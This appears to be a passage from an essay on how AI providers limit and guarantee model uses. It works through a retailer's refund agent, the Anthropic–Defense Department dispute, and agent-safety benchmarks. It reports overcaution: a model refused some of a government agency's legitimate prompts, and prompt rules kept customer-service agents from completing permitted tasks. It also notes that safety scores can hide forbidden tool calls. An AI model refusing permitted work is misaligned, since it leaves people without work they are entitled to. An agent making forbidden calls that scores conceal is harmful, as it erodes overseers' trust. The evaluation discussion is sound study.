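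MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned the appeals court that its ruling would discourage AI companies from setting safeguards. Taking the customer's side, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in military operations. This objection is strongest when the provider decides case by case. Michael stated in a court declaration that, under one of Anthropic's proposals, the department would have had to call the company in real time to request an exception. A shop would also reject such an arrangement with the supplier of its refund software. A written condition that stays fixed for the life of a model version avoids most of the problem, because the customer can plan around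 it.

The two sides might have settled the question of weapons by replacing the ban with a limit on Anthropic's guarantee, so that the department could use the model for weapons but Anthropic would promise nothing if it did. That would satisfy a customer who bears its own losses, as the retailer does with a bad refund, but not a provider who worries about people outside the contract. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangers soldiers and civilians, and disclaiming reliability would not protect civilians.

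### Breadth or narrowness

The best argument for selling a model broadly is that customers find uses the provider didn't foresee. A contract that listed the permitted uses would forbid these until someone amended the list. Restrictions written for the general public also hinder specialists. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic and its partners had to adapt the service to the agency's work.

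Suppliers in other safety-critical industries do not offer a part for every use. STMicroelectronics, for example, attaches assumptions of use to its car microcontroller. But chip companies also sell ordinary chips to anyone, usually with terms that exclude life-support equipment unless the company agrees in writing. The industry therefore sells chips widely but guarantees them only under narrow conditions, and it bans only uses where a failure could kill.

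Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They ask developers to identify a model's reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, and recommend that each organisation take on the risk work for which it has substantially better information or access than others in the chain. They note that their guidance does not cover everything a particular industry needs. For the refund agent, the provider would have to foresee that shops will let its model handle money, and the retailer would have to know its own refund policy.

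### Can an instruction keep a model to one purpose?

The refund contract assumes that the agent handles refunds. Most integrators try to ensure this with a sentence in the system prompt, such as "You only help with orders and refunds." *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests whether such instructions work by giving a model the role of a single-purpose assistant and sending it requests it should accept and others, outside that purpose, that it should decline. The best of the 20 openly available models scored about 80% on a combined measure of accepting and declining correctly, and the paper rates all 20 as highly unsafe in this respect. Short reminders that pointed the model back to the user's question or to its system prompt made it decline many more outside requests.

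Those were 2025 models, and newer ones probably follow instructions better, but the 2026 evidence still gives little reason to rely on instructions alone. In customer-service experiments by Xiao and colleagues, rules in the prompt blocked most forbidden tasks but also stopped the agent from completing many permitted ones. The rules were much less effective with a weaker model. These experiments tested company rules rather than limits on subject matter, but a retailer that tells its agent to stay on topic faces the same trade-off.

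Requests close to an agent's task may be harder for it to handle than clearly unrelated ones. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) simulates colleagues who ask a workplace agent related questions that it has no information to answer, and counts a speculative reply as a failure. A customer might ask the refund agent whether the manufacturer's warranty covers a cracked screen. The question sounds like part of the agent's job, and the shop could be held to a confident wrong answer, as Air Canada was held to its chatbot's.

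Scores on such tests can hide a breach. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), a language model scores each agent's behaviour from 0 to 1. Calling all the necessary tools counts for 0.3, avoiding unnecessary ones for 0.3, using the right resources for 0.2 and avoiding repeated calls for 0.2. An agent that does its job perfectly but also calls one forbidden tool can still score 0.7 or more. This is reasonable for ranking agents, but a contract about permitted tools needs the share of sessions with any forbidden call. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) varies the instructions given to 12 agents. Some prompts express trust in the agent, and others spell out its permission boundaries. The paper then compares safety with task success. The retailer could run the same comparison on its own prompt before deciding how strict to make it.

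Suppose 5% of the retailer's million conversations a year are about something other than refunds, and the agent answers a fifth of those. It then gives 10,000 answers a year that the refund guarantee does not cover. Because the agent has only two tools, harm can come only from what those answers say or from a refund it should not have requested. A recipe would do the retailer almost no harm, but advice on a medicine dose might injure someone. The retailer can have a separate classifier block medical and legal questions before they reach the model, and measure how many get through.

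### Between one contract and thousands

The provider could make a modest promise to everyone and stronger promises for named uses, as safety engineers do with weak and strong contracts. The cost of testing a stronger promise depends on how easy the tests are to score. If a program can score each refund conversation and running it costs 20 cents, 30,000 conversations cost $6,000 for each model version, or $6 per shop if 1,000 shops split the cost. Medical advice needs expert readers, and at two minutes a transcript, 30,000 transcripts take 1,000 hours of a clinician's time. Providers would therefore probably start with common uses that programs can score and leave the uses with the greatest potential for harm until last.

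A provider can also build a product for one field, but this can narrow who the customers are without narrowing what they do. Claude Gov served one government, yet its users could do more with it than commercial customers could with the ordinary model, and Anthropic could not see what they did. The contract for a health product could assume that a clinician reads every answer before a patient does. This would support a stronger guarantee, as long as the hospital measures whether its clinicians do so. An access tier for security professionals raises the same difficulty.

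With certification, the integrators who need the testing pay for it. A group of shops could pay an independent laboratory to test one model version with a standard refund scaffold, and each shop that uses exactly that configuration could cite the result. The laboratory needs only ordinary access to the model, so the provider cannot prevent the test. However, the provider has promised nothing and can withdraw the version, at which point the certificate expires. A laboratory that depends on the shops' fees also has a reason to be lenient. Publishing the failed conversations along with the failure rate would let others check its judgement.

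Unlike a provider, an insurer pays when a condition fails, so it has a reason to ask for conditions. If an insurer covered the retailer's losses from a corrupted prompt, a weekly check of the prompt would save it far more than the check costs, and it could refuse cover without one. But if the insurer can also reject a claim because the checks had lapsed, the retailer may not learn that the condition was broken until it loses its cover.

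Insurers also dislike losses that hit many policyholders at once, and one faulty model update could affect thousands on the same morning. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. An insurer that does offer cover will probably cap its total payout for any single model, so a retailer using a popular model may find that other shops' claims have used up the cap.
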